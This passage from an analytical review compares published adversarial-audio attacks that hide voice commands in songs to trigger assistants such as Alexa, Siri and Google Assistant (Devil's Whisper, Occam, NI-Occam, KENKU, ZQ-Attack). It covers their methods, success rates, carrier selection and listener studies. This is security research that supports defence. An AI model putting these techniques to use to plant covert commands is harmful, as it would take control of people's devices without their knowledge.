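A song counted as working if it succeeded at least twice in 30 playings, but only one of the 49 songs passed with so few successes. It carried the longest of the IBM sentences, "A partnership is a business owned by two or more people". On the real assistants, the lowest count was four out of 30, so a slightly stricter rule would barely have changed the headline figure.

Under a much stricter rule requiring ten successes in 30 playings, the number of successful commands would fall from 49 to 38. Chen and colleagues describe these 38 as succeeding more than a third of the time, although two of them succeeded exactly a third of the time. Half of all 50 commands worked in more than half of the playings. Only four worked at least 90% of the time, and only "Echo, what is the weather?" worked every time.

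Overall, a little more than half of the plays worked. An attacker can improve the chances by repeating the command within the song. If each attempt were independent, a song that works four times in 30 would have about an even chance of working at least once in five attempts.

The 30 playings in a series are unlikely to be fully independent, because much depends on the equipment and its position. Chen, Yuan and colleagues state in their conference slides that they kept distance, volume and position the same throughout a series. Each rate therefore describes one arrangement of one loudspeaker and one device, and other results in the same study suggest how much the rate could change in a different arrangement.

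In July 2019, the song for "Okay Google, play music" triggered the Google Home in three of ten playings. In October, a song with practically the same SNR, and so probably the same recording, worked in 28 of 30. Between the two tests, Chen and colleagues changed the loudspeaker and the device that played the song, and Google may have changed its recogniser. What appears to be the same song triggered Google Assistant on a phone in only eight of 30 playings that October. "Take a picture" worked five times on the phone and 24 times on the Home, while "turn off the light" worked about equally often on both.

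Chen and colleagues used an iPhone SE for nine of the ten commands that succeeded on Google Assistant. The song for the tenth, turning on the Wi-Fi, failed on that phone but worked on an iPhone 8 with a newer model of loudspeaker. They say that volume, distance and even the brand of loudspeaker can greatly affect how often a song works.

### Loudness and distance

Small portable JBL speakers played the songs at about 65 to 75 dB in rooms with a background level of about 50 dB. Chen and colleagues cite 65 dB for a conversation at three feet and 76 dB for music in a living room, so the attack needed no unusual volume.

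Distance was more of a restriction. The loudspeaker stood between 5 and 50 cm from the device in most tests, and up to 200 cm from the Echo. "Echo, turn off the light" still worked from 200 cm and "Hey Cortana, open the website" from 50 cm. The songs carrying these commands were two of the most reliable, with 28 and 29 successes in 30, so the weaker songs probably had a shorter range. Some of the difference in range between the two devices may be because the Echo is made to take commands from across a room, while the Cortana app ran on a phone.

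The songs' two-metre range was only slightly more than the maximum Zhang and colleagues reached with ultrasound in 2017, but the songs needed just an ordinary loudspeaker.

### Would a song with a voice mixed in do as well?

An attacker could skip all this calculation and mix a recording of a synthetic voice speaking the command into the song at low volume. Chen and colleagues tested this in July 2019 with the eight commands they had used for CommanderSong. They made two mixes for each command, one that triggered the device about as often as their altered song did and one with about the same SNR as that song. In the SNR for the mixes, the song is the signal and the voice is the perturbation.

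| Command and device | Altered song | Mix with similar success | Mix with similar SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a picture (Google Assistant) | 5/10 at 6.5 dB | 6/10 at 7.2 dB | 9/10 at 6.5 dB |
| Navigate to my home (Google Assistant) | 4/10 at 12.0 dB | 3/10 at 4.1 dB | 0/10 at 12.0 dB |
| Turn off the light (Google Home) | 7/10 at 10.7 dB | 6/10 at 4.1 dB | 0/10 at 10.8 dB |
| Play music (Google Home) | 3/10 at 11.6 dB | 2/10 at 4.5 dB | 0/10 at 11.6 dB |
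| Open the website (Cortana) | 8/10 at 12.0 dB | 6/10 at 0.2 dB | 0/10 at 12.0 dB |
| Make it warmer (Cortana) | 9/10 at 9.3 dB | 9/10 at 3.4 dB | 0/10 at 9.4 dB |
| Turn off the computer (Echo) | 7/10 at 14.3 dB | 6/10 at 3.4 dB | 0/10 at 14.3 dB |
| Call my wife (Echo) | 3/10 at 10.9 dB | 4/10 at −0.8 dB | 0/10 at 10.8 dB |

For seven of the eight commands, the voice never triggered the device at the SNR of the altered song. To work about as often as the altered song, the voice had to be 6 to 12 dB stronger relative to the music, with an average of 8.9 dB, or nearly eight times the power. For "call my wife", it had to be stronger than the song. Each entry covers only ten playings, so small differences in success are not meaningful, but seven rows of zeros are unlikely to be due to chance.

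"Take a picture" is the exception. At the same SNR of 6.5 dB, the plain voice worked nine times in ten and the altered song five times. This altered song also had by far the largest perturbation of the eight. The voice was probably strong enough at that SNR for Google Assistant to recognise without optimisation. Eight of the 49 working songs in the October tests had an SNR below 7 dB, and for some of them a mixed-in voice might have worked just as well on the device. However, it would have been easier for people to hear. In the listener survey, most participants identified the spoken "take a picture" and none identified the optimised version.

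### The songs that stopped working on Siri

Apple offered no public speech service, so Chen and colleagues could not train a substitute for Siri. They used songs made for the other assistants, five for Google's and one each for Microsoft's and Amazon's. They removed the wake words and played the songs after Siri had been activated, so the test did not cover activation. All seven commands worked in January 2019, which is striking because the songs were made without any information from Apple. For "What is the weather?", a song made with Kaldi alone was enough.

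The songs stopped working on Siri in July 2019. To find out why, Chen and colleagues played it eight of the simple mixes of song and synthetic voice, and only one worked. They concluded that Apple might have updated Siri to ignore speech with music in the background. If so, the update blocked the songs without having to recognise adversarial audio.

The evidence for this is weak. Chen and colleagues do not specify which eight mixes they used. If these were the mixes with the weaker voice, one success in eight is the same rate they had achieved on the assistants they were made for. Chen and colleagues also report no test of the mixes on Siri in January, so it is unclear whether Siri's recognition of ordinary speech over music had changed. A routine update of the neural network would be a simpler explanation, and they warn that even a small update can make a working song fail.

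Whatever the cause, the episode shows a weakness of the attack. The company can change its recogniser at any time, even without knowing about the songs. An attacker can then query the updated service and make new songs, but can't replace copies that people have already downloaded. Chen and colleagues suggest adapting the existing substitute model after an update, but leave this to future research.

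### What remains of the tested products

Microsoft has discontinued Cortana. It ended support for the phone app, the version used in these tests, after 31 March 2021. According to Microsoft's *End of support for Cortana*, it ended support for the Windows app in spring 2023 and removed the last Cortana functions from Outlook's mobile app in June 2024.

Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, its newer assistant. Phone users began to lose the option of switching back to Assistant in September 2026, according to *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026). *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the date Assistant will stop working on those devices. Some older speakers can still be used after that, since Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists the first-generation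 Home Mini among those that can run Gemini. The 2019 results can't be applied to Gemini without new tests, even on the same speaker.

Of the devices attacked, the first-generation Echo comes closest to still working as it did then. Amazon's *Compatibility of Alexa+ with Alexa Built-in Devices* lists it among the devices that cannot run Alexa+, the company's newer assistant, and that keep the original Alexa. But recognition usually runs on the company's servers, so Amazon can replace the recogniser without changing the speaker, and a song that turned off the light in 2019 may well do nothing today.

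## Occam and later attacks that need less information about the recogniser

Devil's Whisper depends on the confidence score that a speech service returns with each transcript. Ordinary users have little need for this number, so a company can stop returning it. The services of Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK returned only text when Zheng, Jiang and colleagues tested them for *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021). The paper presents two attacks that don't need the score. Occam uses only the final transcripts, and NI-Occam uses no information from the target.

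With a confidence score, attackers can tell whether a small change to the song has helped, even if the transcript stays the same. Without one, they see a difference only when the transcript changes, and most small changes don't alter it. Attackers who send no queries can't check whether a finished song works on the target, so they have to rely on a song made using recognisers on their own computers also working there.

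These restrictions also make an attack more realistic. An attacker can't query Siri's recogniser at all, and where a company does offer a public speech service, queries take time and money. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that the company can easily detect a long series of very similar recordings.

### Occam: from the command back to the song

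Yuan and colleagues started from the song and changed it until Kaldi transcribed the command. Occam works in the opposite direction. It starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command, which the target already transcribes correctly, and brings this recording as close to the song as possible. With x for the song, x′ for the current recording, C for the recogniser and t for the command, the quantity to minimise is:

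*L(x′) = distance between x′ and x, if C(x′) = t; otherwise L(x′) = ∞.*

Because of the infinite value, the attacker rejects any version that the service doesn't transcribe as the command, however close it is to the song. The attacker first looks for the point between the voice and the song at which the transcript changes. From there, the attacker makes small random changes, keeping each one only if it brings the recording closer to the song and the service still returns the command.

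The main difficulty is that a recording usually has nearly 100,000 samples, and changing all of them randomly at once rarely improves the result. Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the samples into groups and vary one group at a time, keeping the best values found so far for the rest. Within a group, an evolution strategy makes larger changes in the directions that have worked before. The program also tries several ways of forming groups, for example by time or at random, and favours those that have helped most.

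The division into groups accounts for much of the result. With the same number of queries on five commercial services, the evolution strategy reached an average SNR of 7.11 dB without grouping, while Occam reached 14.37 dB, so Occam's perturbation had less than a fifth of the power.

For these tests, Zheng and colleagues used ten commands and ten soft and pop songs from the CommanderSong collection. All ten commands worked when sent as audio files to the services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK. The average SNR ranged from 10.74 dB for Microsoft to 17.84 dB for Alibaba. The paper's abstract gives an overall average of 14.23 dB, which also includes four tests on speaker recognition (software that identifies who is talking).

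Occam's 100% success rate is unsurprising, because the search starts from a recording that works and never accepts one that doesn't. Five other text-only methods also reached 100% in the same tests, but Occam's recordings were closer to the song. The other methods' average SNRs were only 6.2 to 8.5 dB.

In a test on DeepSpeech with songs, starting from the command made Occam more reliable than two older attacks, but its perturbations were larger. Occam succeeded in all ten attempts, at 12.9 dB, where a higher figure means a smaller perturbation. The older attacks, which use DeepSpeech's internal scores, succeeded in only one and four of ten attempts, at 23.8 and 21.6 dB.

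The size of the perturbation also varied greatly between commands. Zheng and colleagues tried 60 further commands on Alibaba's service, and all of them worked, at an average of 17.27 dB. The perturbation had little more than 1% of the song's amplitude for "What time is it" (38 dB), but about 35% for "Turn off the window" (9 dB).

Because Occam uses less information than Devil's Whisper, it needs far more queries. It used 30,000 for each altered song, or 10,000 with Google. At one query a second, 30,000 would take more than eight hours.

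Occam is also only a file attack. Its search ends close to the point where the transcript changes, so the hidden command is probably as fragile as those in the CommanderSong files.

Zheng and colleagues tested Devil's Whisper on the same five services and found a success rate of about 50%, at an average SNR of 9.23 dB. Three of the services returned no confidence scores, so the researchers had to skip the step that uses them. The attack worked for 14 of 30 commands on those three services and 13 of 20 on Google's and Microsoft's, so the missing scores explain only part of the low rate.

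### NI-Occam: songs made without any queries

NI-Occam relies entirely on transfer. The attacker makes the songs with Kaldi's ASpIRE model and the label-matching method from CommanderSong, a combination that had transferred poorly to commercial assistants in 2019. The main change is the addition of very loud random noise to the song during optimisation, which is gradually reduced. At first the noise drowns out the song, so gradient descent can't rely much on sounds already in the music and rebuilds the spoken command more completely. Zheng and colleagues expected songs with more characteristics of natural speech to transfer better.

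The researchers played the altered songs through a small JBL loudspeaker about 15 cm from each device in a quiet laboratory. The carriers were again songs, which the paper does not name. A command counted as successful if the device recognised it within three playings. For comparison, they mixed a plain synthetic voice into the carrier at 7 dB.

| Device | Commands that worked, NI-Occam | Average SNR, NI-Occam | Commands that worked, plain voice at 7 dB |
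|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Siri | 6 of 10 | 9.81 dB | 5 of 10 |
| iFLYTEK | 6 of 10 | 9.09 dB | 1 of 10 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 6 of 10 | 9.58 dB | 1 of 10 |
| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 10.36 dB | 1 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 4 of 10 | 9.42 dB | 2 of 10 |

Overall, the optimised songs worked for 26 of 50 commands, at an average SNR of 9.65 dB. The plain voice worked for 10 of 50, even though it was stronger relative to the music, but on Siri it did almost as well as the optimised songs.

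The paper does not give a success rate for individual playings. A song that works in one playing out of five would pass the three-playing test about half the time, so the rate per playing could be well below 52%. When Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 30 playings, the share of successful commands rose to 70% by about the 17th and then stayed there, so the remaining commands apparently did not work at all.

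Success depended more on the command than on the device. "Call my wife", "play music" and "turn off the light" worked on all five devices, while "take a picture" and "make it warmer" failed on all five. The SNR for "turn off the light" was 8.61 dB on every device, so those results probably come from a single recording. If so, one song worked on products from five companies, even though the attacker had not queried any of those products.

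However, the conditions were favourable. The listed commands contain no wake word, so the assistants were probably already listening when the song began. The success rate on Siri and the Echo fell to 20% at a distance of 50 cm in a noisy café.

### KENKU: matching the acoustic features directly

*KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that changes a song so that its Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients approach those of the spoken command, while keeping the perturbation small. The attacker can calculate the coefficients with a fixed formula and measure the perturbation on his own computer, so he doesn't need a neural network to make the altered song. He queries the target only to find the best balance between the two aims. He has to do this once per target, and needs only the transcript.

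KENKU relies on the same loss of information as the noise-like commands of 2015 and 2016. Wu and colleagues report that it is at least 60 times as fast as earlier attacks that use optimisation. In their file tests, it succeeded 100% of the time against services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK.

Fang and colleagues repeated the attack for their 2024 paper and got weaker results. It worked for all ten commands on Microsoft's service, nine on OpenAI's and eight on Tencent's, but for none on Alibaba's. They suspect that Alibaba had updated its recogniser in the meantime. Over the air, the attack worked for seven commands on Siri and nine on Alexa. The average SNR was 12.72 dB.

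### ZQ-Attack: four recognisers as stand-ins

Fang and colleagues' own method, ZQ-Attack, sends no queries and uses four open-source recognisers instead of one. Two use convolutional networks, which are good at detecting short patterns in sound, and two use transformers, which can relate distant parts of a recording to each other. A perturbation that works on all four is more likely to contain features that other recognisers also respond to.

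The attack mixes a synthetic voice into the song, then searches for the position and lowest volume at which all four recognisers still transcribe the command. It next adjusts the perturbation for each recogniser in turn, taking into account the versions it has just made for the others. It limits the change to each sample in proportion to the song's value at that point, whereas CommanderSong applies the same cap throughout.

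Fang and colleagues used five songs from CommanderSong as carriers and practically the same ten commands as Zheng and colleagues. In the file test, all ten commands worked on the services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 21.91 dB, which means the added sound had about 8% of the song's amplitude. Over the air, all ten worked on Siri on an iPhone 13 and on Alexa on a second-generation Echo Dot, at 15.77 dB, with the loudspeaker about 10 cm away in a quiet office. Fang and colleagues do not date the tests, but they describe a 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser as the latest.

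For each command in the over-the-air test, the researchers made ten versions of the altered song and played each up to three times. They counted a command as successful if it worked in any of these playings, up to 30 in all. On average, 6.6 of the ten versions worked, so an attacker with only one version would have about a two-in-three chance of success within three playings.

The file results on 16 open-source recognisers show a similar difference. For each command and recogniser, at least one version worked, but on average only 65% of the versions worked on a given recogniser. Ten of the 16 were larger models of the same four types the attack had used, which makes transfer easier.

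"Zero-query" therefore describes how the attacker makes the songs, but he still has to try them on the target to find out which versions work. The published SNRs also seem to depend on choosing versions this way. "Call my wife" has an SNR of 18.4 dB on Microsoft's service and 16.9 dB on Alibaba's, so the versions must differ.

Even so, transfer had improved considerably since the Kaldi songs failed in 2019. When the attack used only one of the four open-source recognisers and a single carrier, an average of 81% of commands still worked. Part of the improvement probably comes from starting with synthetic speech, which any recogniser should be able to transcribe if it is loud enough.

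Better recognisers may be another reason. Fang and colleagues compared 20 open-source recognisers and found that those that made fewer errors on ordinary speech were more likely to transcribe the hidden command. They suggest that more capable recognisers detect subtler details of the sound. If so, improvements that help an assistant recognise its owner's speech over loud music could also make it easier to attack with a song.

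### How far the results can be compared

The table gives command success rates throughout. Those for KENKU come from Fang and colleagues' repetition of the attack.

| Attack | Information from the target | Queries | Test | Commands that worked | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper (2020) | Text and confidence score | About 1,500 for ten commands | Air | 49 of 50 (at least 2 of 30 playings) | 7.9 to 12.1 dB, by device |
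| Occam (2021) | Text | 10,000 to 30,000 per song | File | 50 of 50 | 14.4 dB |
| NI-Occam (2021) | None | 0 | Air | 26 of 50 (at least 1 of 3 playings) | 9.7 dB |
| KENKU (2023) | Text | A small number per target | File | 27 of 40 | 12.7 dB |
| | | | Air | 16 of 20 | 12.7 dB |
| ZQ-Attack (2024) | None | 0 | File | 40 of 40 | 21.9 dB |
| | | | Air | 20 of 20 (at least 1 of up to 30 playings) | 15.8 dB |

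The over-the-air success rates are not directly comparable because the attackers had different numbers of attempts. Devil's Whisper required two successes from a single song, while ZQ-Attack required one success in up to 30 playings spread over ten versions. NI-Occam's success rate was 52% with only three playings and 70% with more, so the 70% is the fairer figure to compare with the 98% for Devil's Whisper. The published results allow a success rate per playing to be calculated only for Devil's Whisper.

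The SNRs are also hard to compare, even within one kind of test. They usually cover only songs that worked, so NI-Occam's average leaves out its 24 failures. SNR also depends on how much of the carrier the perturbation occupies. If the perturbation fills a quarter of a clip, the SNR of the whole clip is about 6 dB higher than that of the quarter alone. Zheng and colleagues warn that people may easily notice a disturbance concentrated in a short passage even when the overall SNR is high.

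Fang and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their own comparison by testing the attacks on the same targets. Occam again succeeded with all 40 commands in the file test, at 12.54 dB, so ZQ-Attack's perturbation had about a ninth of the power of Occam's. Over the air, NI-Occam worked for nine of 20 commands at 8.38 dB. Zheng and colleagues had reported ten of 20 for Siri and the Echo in 2021, which suggests that updates over the following three years did little to stop the attack.

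This check was not independent, because Qian Wang, Qi Li and Chao Shen co-authored the papers on Occam, KENKU and ZQ-Attack. A replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

*Hearing Without Noticing* (2026) introduces an algorithm that selects the music in which to hide the command. The paper reports a higher success rate than earlier methods in tests on five commercial speech services and three voice assistants. Earlier attacks mostly took their songs from an existing collection and focused on making the perturbation smaller.

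## Which songs work as carriers: genre, language and sound spectrum

Devil's Whisper, Occam and ZQ-Attack all drew on the same 20 songs for their main tests with songs. Yuan and colleagues had used this collection in their file test, and it contains five songs each of soft, popular, rock and rap music. A good carrier must let the recogniser pick up the command but hide it from listeners, and a song that is good at one can be bad at the other.

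### Genre and the recogniser

Yuan and colleagues chose songs from four genres to see whether the type of song mattered. Genre made little difference for Kaldi. Songs from every genre worked when submitted as audio files, and the researchers concluded that a random song can serve as a carrier.

The only difference between genres that the paper reports is in computing time. Some rock songs, such as "Bang Bang" and "Soaked", usually took longer to alter than other songs with the same command. The paper gives no times for individual songs and suggests that an unstable rhythm was probably the cause. This is doubtful, because Kaldi's acoustic model processes short frames of sound and does not depend on a steady beat. Loud drums and distorted guitars spread energy over many frequencies, which would make a song harder to alter by gradient descent and could explain the delay equally well. The genre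 labels are also loose, since the rock group includes "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together", the title of a Taylor Swift pop single.

The extra time matters little to an attacker who knows the recogniser, since he has to make the song only once. The choice of song matters more when he doesn't know the recogniser. Chen and colleagues left out rock and rap when they chose carriers for Devil's Whisper because they considered soft and popular songs less noisy, which would make the perturbation more likely to overwhelm the music and reach the recogniser.

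The researchers tried the ten remaining songs with one command for each of two speech services. The command for Google's service was a request for directions home, and the one for Microsoft's was an instruction to switch off the bedroom light. All ten songs could carry the commands. After listening to the results, the researchers dropped four of the five soft songs and one of the five popular songs because they found them more noticeable than the rest. They ran all their main tests with the other five, one soft and four popular.

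The high success rates in Devil's Whisper therefore apply to songs that the researchers had already screened. They report only that at least two of these five songs gave effective and inconspicuous results for each command and target.

### Is soft music a good carrier?

The rejection of four soft songs conflicts with the CommanderSong survey, in which only 15% of listeners noticed anything abnormal in the soft songs, compared with 23% to 28% for the other genres. Both research groups used the same five soft songs, so their results must differ because of how they altered the songs or who judged them.

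Yuan and colleagues targeted Kaldi, whose internals they knew, and needed only a small perturbation. Judging by the average SNRs, Chen and colleagues needed perturbations about 1.3 to 2 times as high in amplitude, relative to the song, for the Google and Microsoft services. A quiet piece may be able to hide the smaller change but not the larger one.

The listeners also differed. In the survey, 204 online workers, who did not know the commands, reported whether they heard anything abnormal. In the later selection, the researchers listened to their own altered songs and picked out the more noticeable ones. They could have rejected a song that most of the online workers would have accepted.

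Another possible factor is that some of the soft pieces have no singing. Yuan and colleagues list titles without performers, but "A Comme Amour" and "Mariage d'Amour" are well-known piano pieces from Richard Clayderman's repertoire. "Castle in the Sky" may be Joe Hisaishi's film theme. "Heart and Soul" and "Lotus" are too common as titles to show which pieces were used.

An instrumental piece should make the recogniser's task easier, because no words compete with the command. Schönherr and colleagues recommended carriers without speech for this reason. But the command may also be easier for listeners to notice, because they cannot attribute a stray syllable to a singer. In the CommanderSong survey, listeners noticed the two Clayderman titles most often among the soft pieces, at 33% and 18%, compared with 6% to 12% for the other three. Yakura and Sakuma similarly found that "ok google" needed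 a larger perturbation in a Bach cello suite than in a pop song. However, "Castle in the Sky" was the least noticed of the survey's 20 songs, and if that recording was also instrumental, the lack of singing cannot be the whole explanation.

The survey's ranking of genres is uncertain because, although it had plenty of listeners, it used only five songs per genre, and songs within a genre differed widely. "Mariage d'Amour" alone raised the soft average from 11% to 15%, and only two of the 15 songs in the other genres were noticed more often. A rank comparison of the five soft songs with the other 15 gives a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fewer listeners had heard the soft songs before (13%, against 32% to 41% for the other genres), so fewer could compare the altered version with the original.

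Yuan and colleagues attribute the success of soft music to sounds in these songs that line up better with the phonemes of the command. If so, soft songs should have needed smaller perturbations, but the paper reports SNRs only by command and not by genre. The survey measured what people noticed, so it can't show which sounds helped the recogniser detect the command.

The ranking also applies only to songs made for the file test. The six over-the-air songs have no genre labels, and a similar share of listeners, between 59% and 68%, noticed something abnormal in each. The choice of song seems to make little difference to whether listeners notice something when the perturbation is nearly as strong as the music.

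### Three types of song by spectrum

Chen and colleagues later looked for a better guide than genre. They tried to hide the same two commands in each of the 20 songs, including the rock and rap they had avoided before. They counted a song as suitable if both commands worked after a single round of the attack and the altered song sounded inconspicuous to the researchers and other members of their group.

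They sorted the songs into three types:

- songs that were easy to alter successfully, but in which people noticed the change;
- songs that were easy to alter successfully and in which people did not notice the change;
- songs that were hard to alter successfully.

A song described as "hard" may still work as a carrier. All ten soft and popular songs carried both commands in the earlier trial, and the full attack can run for several rounds. The paper does not give the songs' genres or the number of songs of each type.

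Chen and colleagues say that the easy and inconspicuous songs distribute their energy similarly over the spectrum. They illustrate each type with a spectrogram of one song, which shows time from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and the power at each point as colour. The spectrograms cover a little over two seconds and frequencies up to 4 kHz, which is roughly the range that a telephone transmits and enough to understand speech.

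In such a picture, a held piano note appears as a few thin horizontal lines, one for its pitch and the others for its overtones, with little energy between them. A drum beat makes a vertical stripe because it is short and contains many frequencies at once. Distorted guitars and dense electronic sounds can fill most of the area.

These patterns might matter because of masking. If a song leaves large gaps in its frequency spectrum, little in the music covers the command there, so the recogniser can pick it up easily, but listeners hear it too. A song that fills the whole range would mask a perturbation well, but the attacker has to change much more before the recogniser responds to the command. The best carriers would then lie in between, with enough sound at speech frequencies to cover the perturbation but not so much that it drowns out the command.

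This would fit both the soft songs that worked but were too noticeable and the rock songs that took longer to alter. It remains a conjecture, however, because Chen and colleagues print examples but give no measurement for assigning a new song to one of the types. One could test it by measuring the gaps in each song before altering it, predicting the song's type, and checking how often the prediction is right.

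### The trial with 100 chart songs

Chen and colleagues also tested the 100 songs on the American Billboard chart for the week of 4 November 2018. They used the clip from the 60th to the 63rd second of each song as the carrier. They hid two commands for Microsoft's speech service and two for Google's.

| Command | Speech service | Songs that worked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hey Cortana, what is the weather? | Microsoft | 59 |
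| Hey Cortana, make it warmer | Microsoft | 56 |
| Okay Google, turn off the light | Google | 58 |
| Okay Google, navigate to my home | Google | 60 |

Of the 400 combinations, 233 (58%) worked. A random song is therefore a much less reliable carrier for a commercial recogniser than it was for Kaldi. The tests used speech services rather than devices, so the share that would work through a loudspeaker is probably lower.

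An attacker who can use any song can easily get around this by trying several. If each song had an independent 58% chance of working, at least one of five would work about 99% of the time. This helps explain how Devil's Whisper could succeed with nearly every command even though many songs fail. Which songs work matters more to an attacker who needs a particular one, for example because it is currently popular.

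The totals for the four commands are similar, but they could come from largely the same songs or from different ones. If successes for the different commands were unrelated, 11 or 12 songs would be expected to carry all four. If success depended entirely on the song, as many as 56 could. Chen and colleagues do not report how much the sets of successful songs overlapped, which would be the most direct evidence on whether some songs are inherently better carriers.

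Twenty students listened to the successful songs and reported any commands they could recognise. The researchers then sorted the 100 chart songs into the same three types and found that most had spectra consistent with those of the first 20. This gives the classification some support, because the chart songs were a new and larger sample. But the paper again gives no numbers for the types, so it is unclear in how many of the 56 to 60 successful songs per command the listeners also failed to recognise the command.

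Using the same three seconds of every song made the trial fair but probably understated how well the songs could work as carriers. The 60th second may fall in a loud chorus in one song and a quiet verse in another, so a song that failed might have worked with a different passage. The results strictly apply only to the 100 segments tested.

Other results suggest that the command's position in the audio matters. Schönherr and colleagues reduced errors by fitting the timing of a command to a speech recording, and ZQ-Attack searches for the best position in the song. Neither result shows how much success varies between a verse and a chorus of the same song, but this would be easy to test with the Billboard method.

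Chen and colleagues left it to future research to find a systematic way of selecting carriers, which *Hearing Without Noticing* attempts. It argues that small perturbations were not enough to keep earlier attacks unnoticed in physical tests on black-box recognisers. It combines music selection with a new loss function (the quantity that the optimisation reduces) intended to make the change less noticeable. Because the two are combined, a better result does not by itself show how much the choice of music contributed.

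### Sirens, trains and conversations

Sounds other than music can also carry commands. Chen and colleagues tried an ambulance siren, a passing train and other sounds, and found that songs were best at both carrying and hiding commands. They give no success rates for the non-musical sounds, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Differences in spectrum may explain this. A siren concentrates its energy in a tone and its overtones, which leaves most speech frequencies uncovered. A passing train produces a broad rumble that could cover a perturbation but also interferes with recognition. A song changes constantly and mixes tones, noise and often a voice, so it probably offers more places where a command can fit. Listeners may also be more suspicious of odd sounds in a siren because they know it as a simple, regular signal.

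Speech can work as a carrier too. The demonstration page of *EvilHarmony*, an attack on commercial recognisers, includes a recording of a two-person debate with the command "what is the weather" hidden in it. The page shows the text that Tencent's speech service returned for the original and altered versions. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often speech carriers work.

Music was a better carrier than speech in Schönherr and colleagues' tests on Kaldi, but speech was better in Carlini and Wagner's tests on DeepSpeech, so it remains unclear which is better in general.

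### Lyrics and their language

Yuan and colleagues preferred to avoid lyrics that resemble the command because listeners might notice them. But such lyrics might well help the recogniser, since the attacker may have less to add if the singer already produces some of the right phonemes. Lyrics that share sounds with the command but none of its words might help the recogniser while being less noticeable to listeners. None of the trials with songs tested this.

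There is hardly any evidence on whether the language of the lyrics affects how well a song works as a carrier. No published trial appears to compare altered songs in different languages while keeping the command and the recogniser the same. The only clearly non-English titles in the original collection are "A Comme Amour" and "Mariage d'Amour", which are probably piano pieces without words. Occam and ZQ-Attack used songs from this collection, so they add new recognisers but no new languages.

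The Billboard trial may have included a few songs in Spanish, but Chen and colleagues do not give results by song. Their device tests also required the assistants to be set to American English and, where the device had a region option, to the United States. The results therefore don't show whether the same songs would work on an assistant set to another language.

Researchers could have tested recognisers in languages other than English as early as 2018. Yuan and colleagues mention that a Mandarin model for Kaldi came out in June 2017, but they attacked only the English one. They also played songs to iFLYTEK's voice-typing app, which handles both Mandarin and English, but used English commands.

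*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends targeted attacks to speech translation systems and also covers adversarial music. Language matters there as the language a system translates from or into, which is a separate question from whether Spanish or English lyrics make a better carrier for an English command.

One can only guess what a proper comparison of languages would find. A recogniser trained on English has to match foreign singing to English sounds, so foreign lyrics could help or hinder a command depending on which sounds they contain. Listeners might be less likely to notice a command in lyrics they don't understand, because they could take an odd syllable for part of the song. Songs that the same singer has recorded in two languages over the same backing track would make a good test, since the lyrics would be almost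 the only difference.

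## What listeners notice

Someone who hears an altered song may think it sounds odd, think someone is talking in the background, or understand the hidden command. Studies often merge these reactions into one question, whether the attack is noticeable, but the share of listeners who have each reaction can differ widely. For example, most listeners may think a song sounds wrong even though none can make out the command.

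Yuan et al. and Chen et al. each surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The table lists the three reactions separately.

| What people heard | Sounded abnormal | Seemed to contain talking or extra words | Command understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong, songs made for the file test | 15% to 28%, by genre | Not given | 0% |
| CommanderSong, over-the-air songs | 65% | Under 1% | 0% |
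| Devil's Whisper, altered songs | 82.5% | 16.1% | 0% on first hearing, 1.4% on second |
| Song with a plain synthetic voice mixed in | 97.1% | 93.9% | 42.9% on first hearing, 64.7% on second |

Nobody in the CommanderSong survey understood a single word of a command. Devil's Whisper counted a command as understood in its survey if the listener recognised more than half of the words.

### The CommanderSong survey

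Yuan and colleagues played all 26 altered songs to each of 204 participants. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds, with the command in the middle four or five seconds. Participants said whether they knew the song and whether they had heard anything abnormal, answering the second question with "no", "not sure", "noisy" or "words different than lyrics". Those who chose "noisy" had to say where they thought the noise came from, and those who chose "words different than lyrics" had to write the words down.

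None of the 204 participants wrote down a word from any command, even after playing a song several times. With a sample of this size, up to about 1.5% of people could still be able to do so. The result is also weaker than it looks because only participants who chose "words different than lyrics" had to write anything, and less than 1% chose that answer for the over-the-air songs. On average, only about a fifth of participants had heard each of these songs before, so someone who caught a fragment of the command could easily have mistaken it for lyrics and answered "no".

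Participants may also have skipped parts of the clips. Playing 26 clips of 20 seconds takes 8 minutes and 40 seconds, but Yuan and colleagues write that the whole survey took about five to six minutes. That leaves 12 to 14 seconds per clip, including time to answer questions. The altered passage would run from roughly the eighth to the twelfth second, so a participant who moved on a little early could have missed some or all of it. The researchers paid only participants who passed an attention check, but passing one such question doesn't prove that someone listened to all 26 clips.

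Yuan and colleagues describe all 26 clips as altered and mention no unaltered songs for comparison, so it is unclear how many people would have found something abnormal in the originals. Qin, Carlini and colleagues included this control in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, and their listeners reported noise in 19% of unaltered speech recordings. If people report faults in unaltered music at the same rate, the 15% for soft songs is not evidence that anyone noticed the perturbation, and the 28% for rock is only nine points above the background rate. The 65% for the over-the-air songs is too high to explain this way.

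The share of listeners who noticed something varied most among rock songs (9% to 41%), followed by soft songs (6% to 33%), rap (14% to 32%) and popular songs (16% to 32%).

In this survey, the share of participants who knew a song was only weakly correlated with the share who heard something abnormal in it (0.23 across the 20 file-test songs). Three quarters of the participants knew "Lose Yourself", but only 14% heard anything abnormal in it, while 14% knew "Gold" and 41% heard something abnormal. The published results give only overall percentages for each song, so they don't show whether the people who knew a particular song noticed the change more often than those who didn't.

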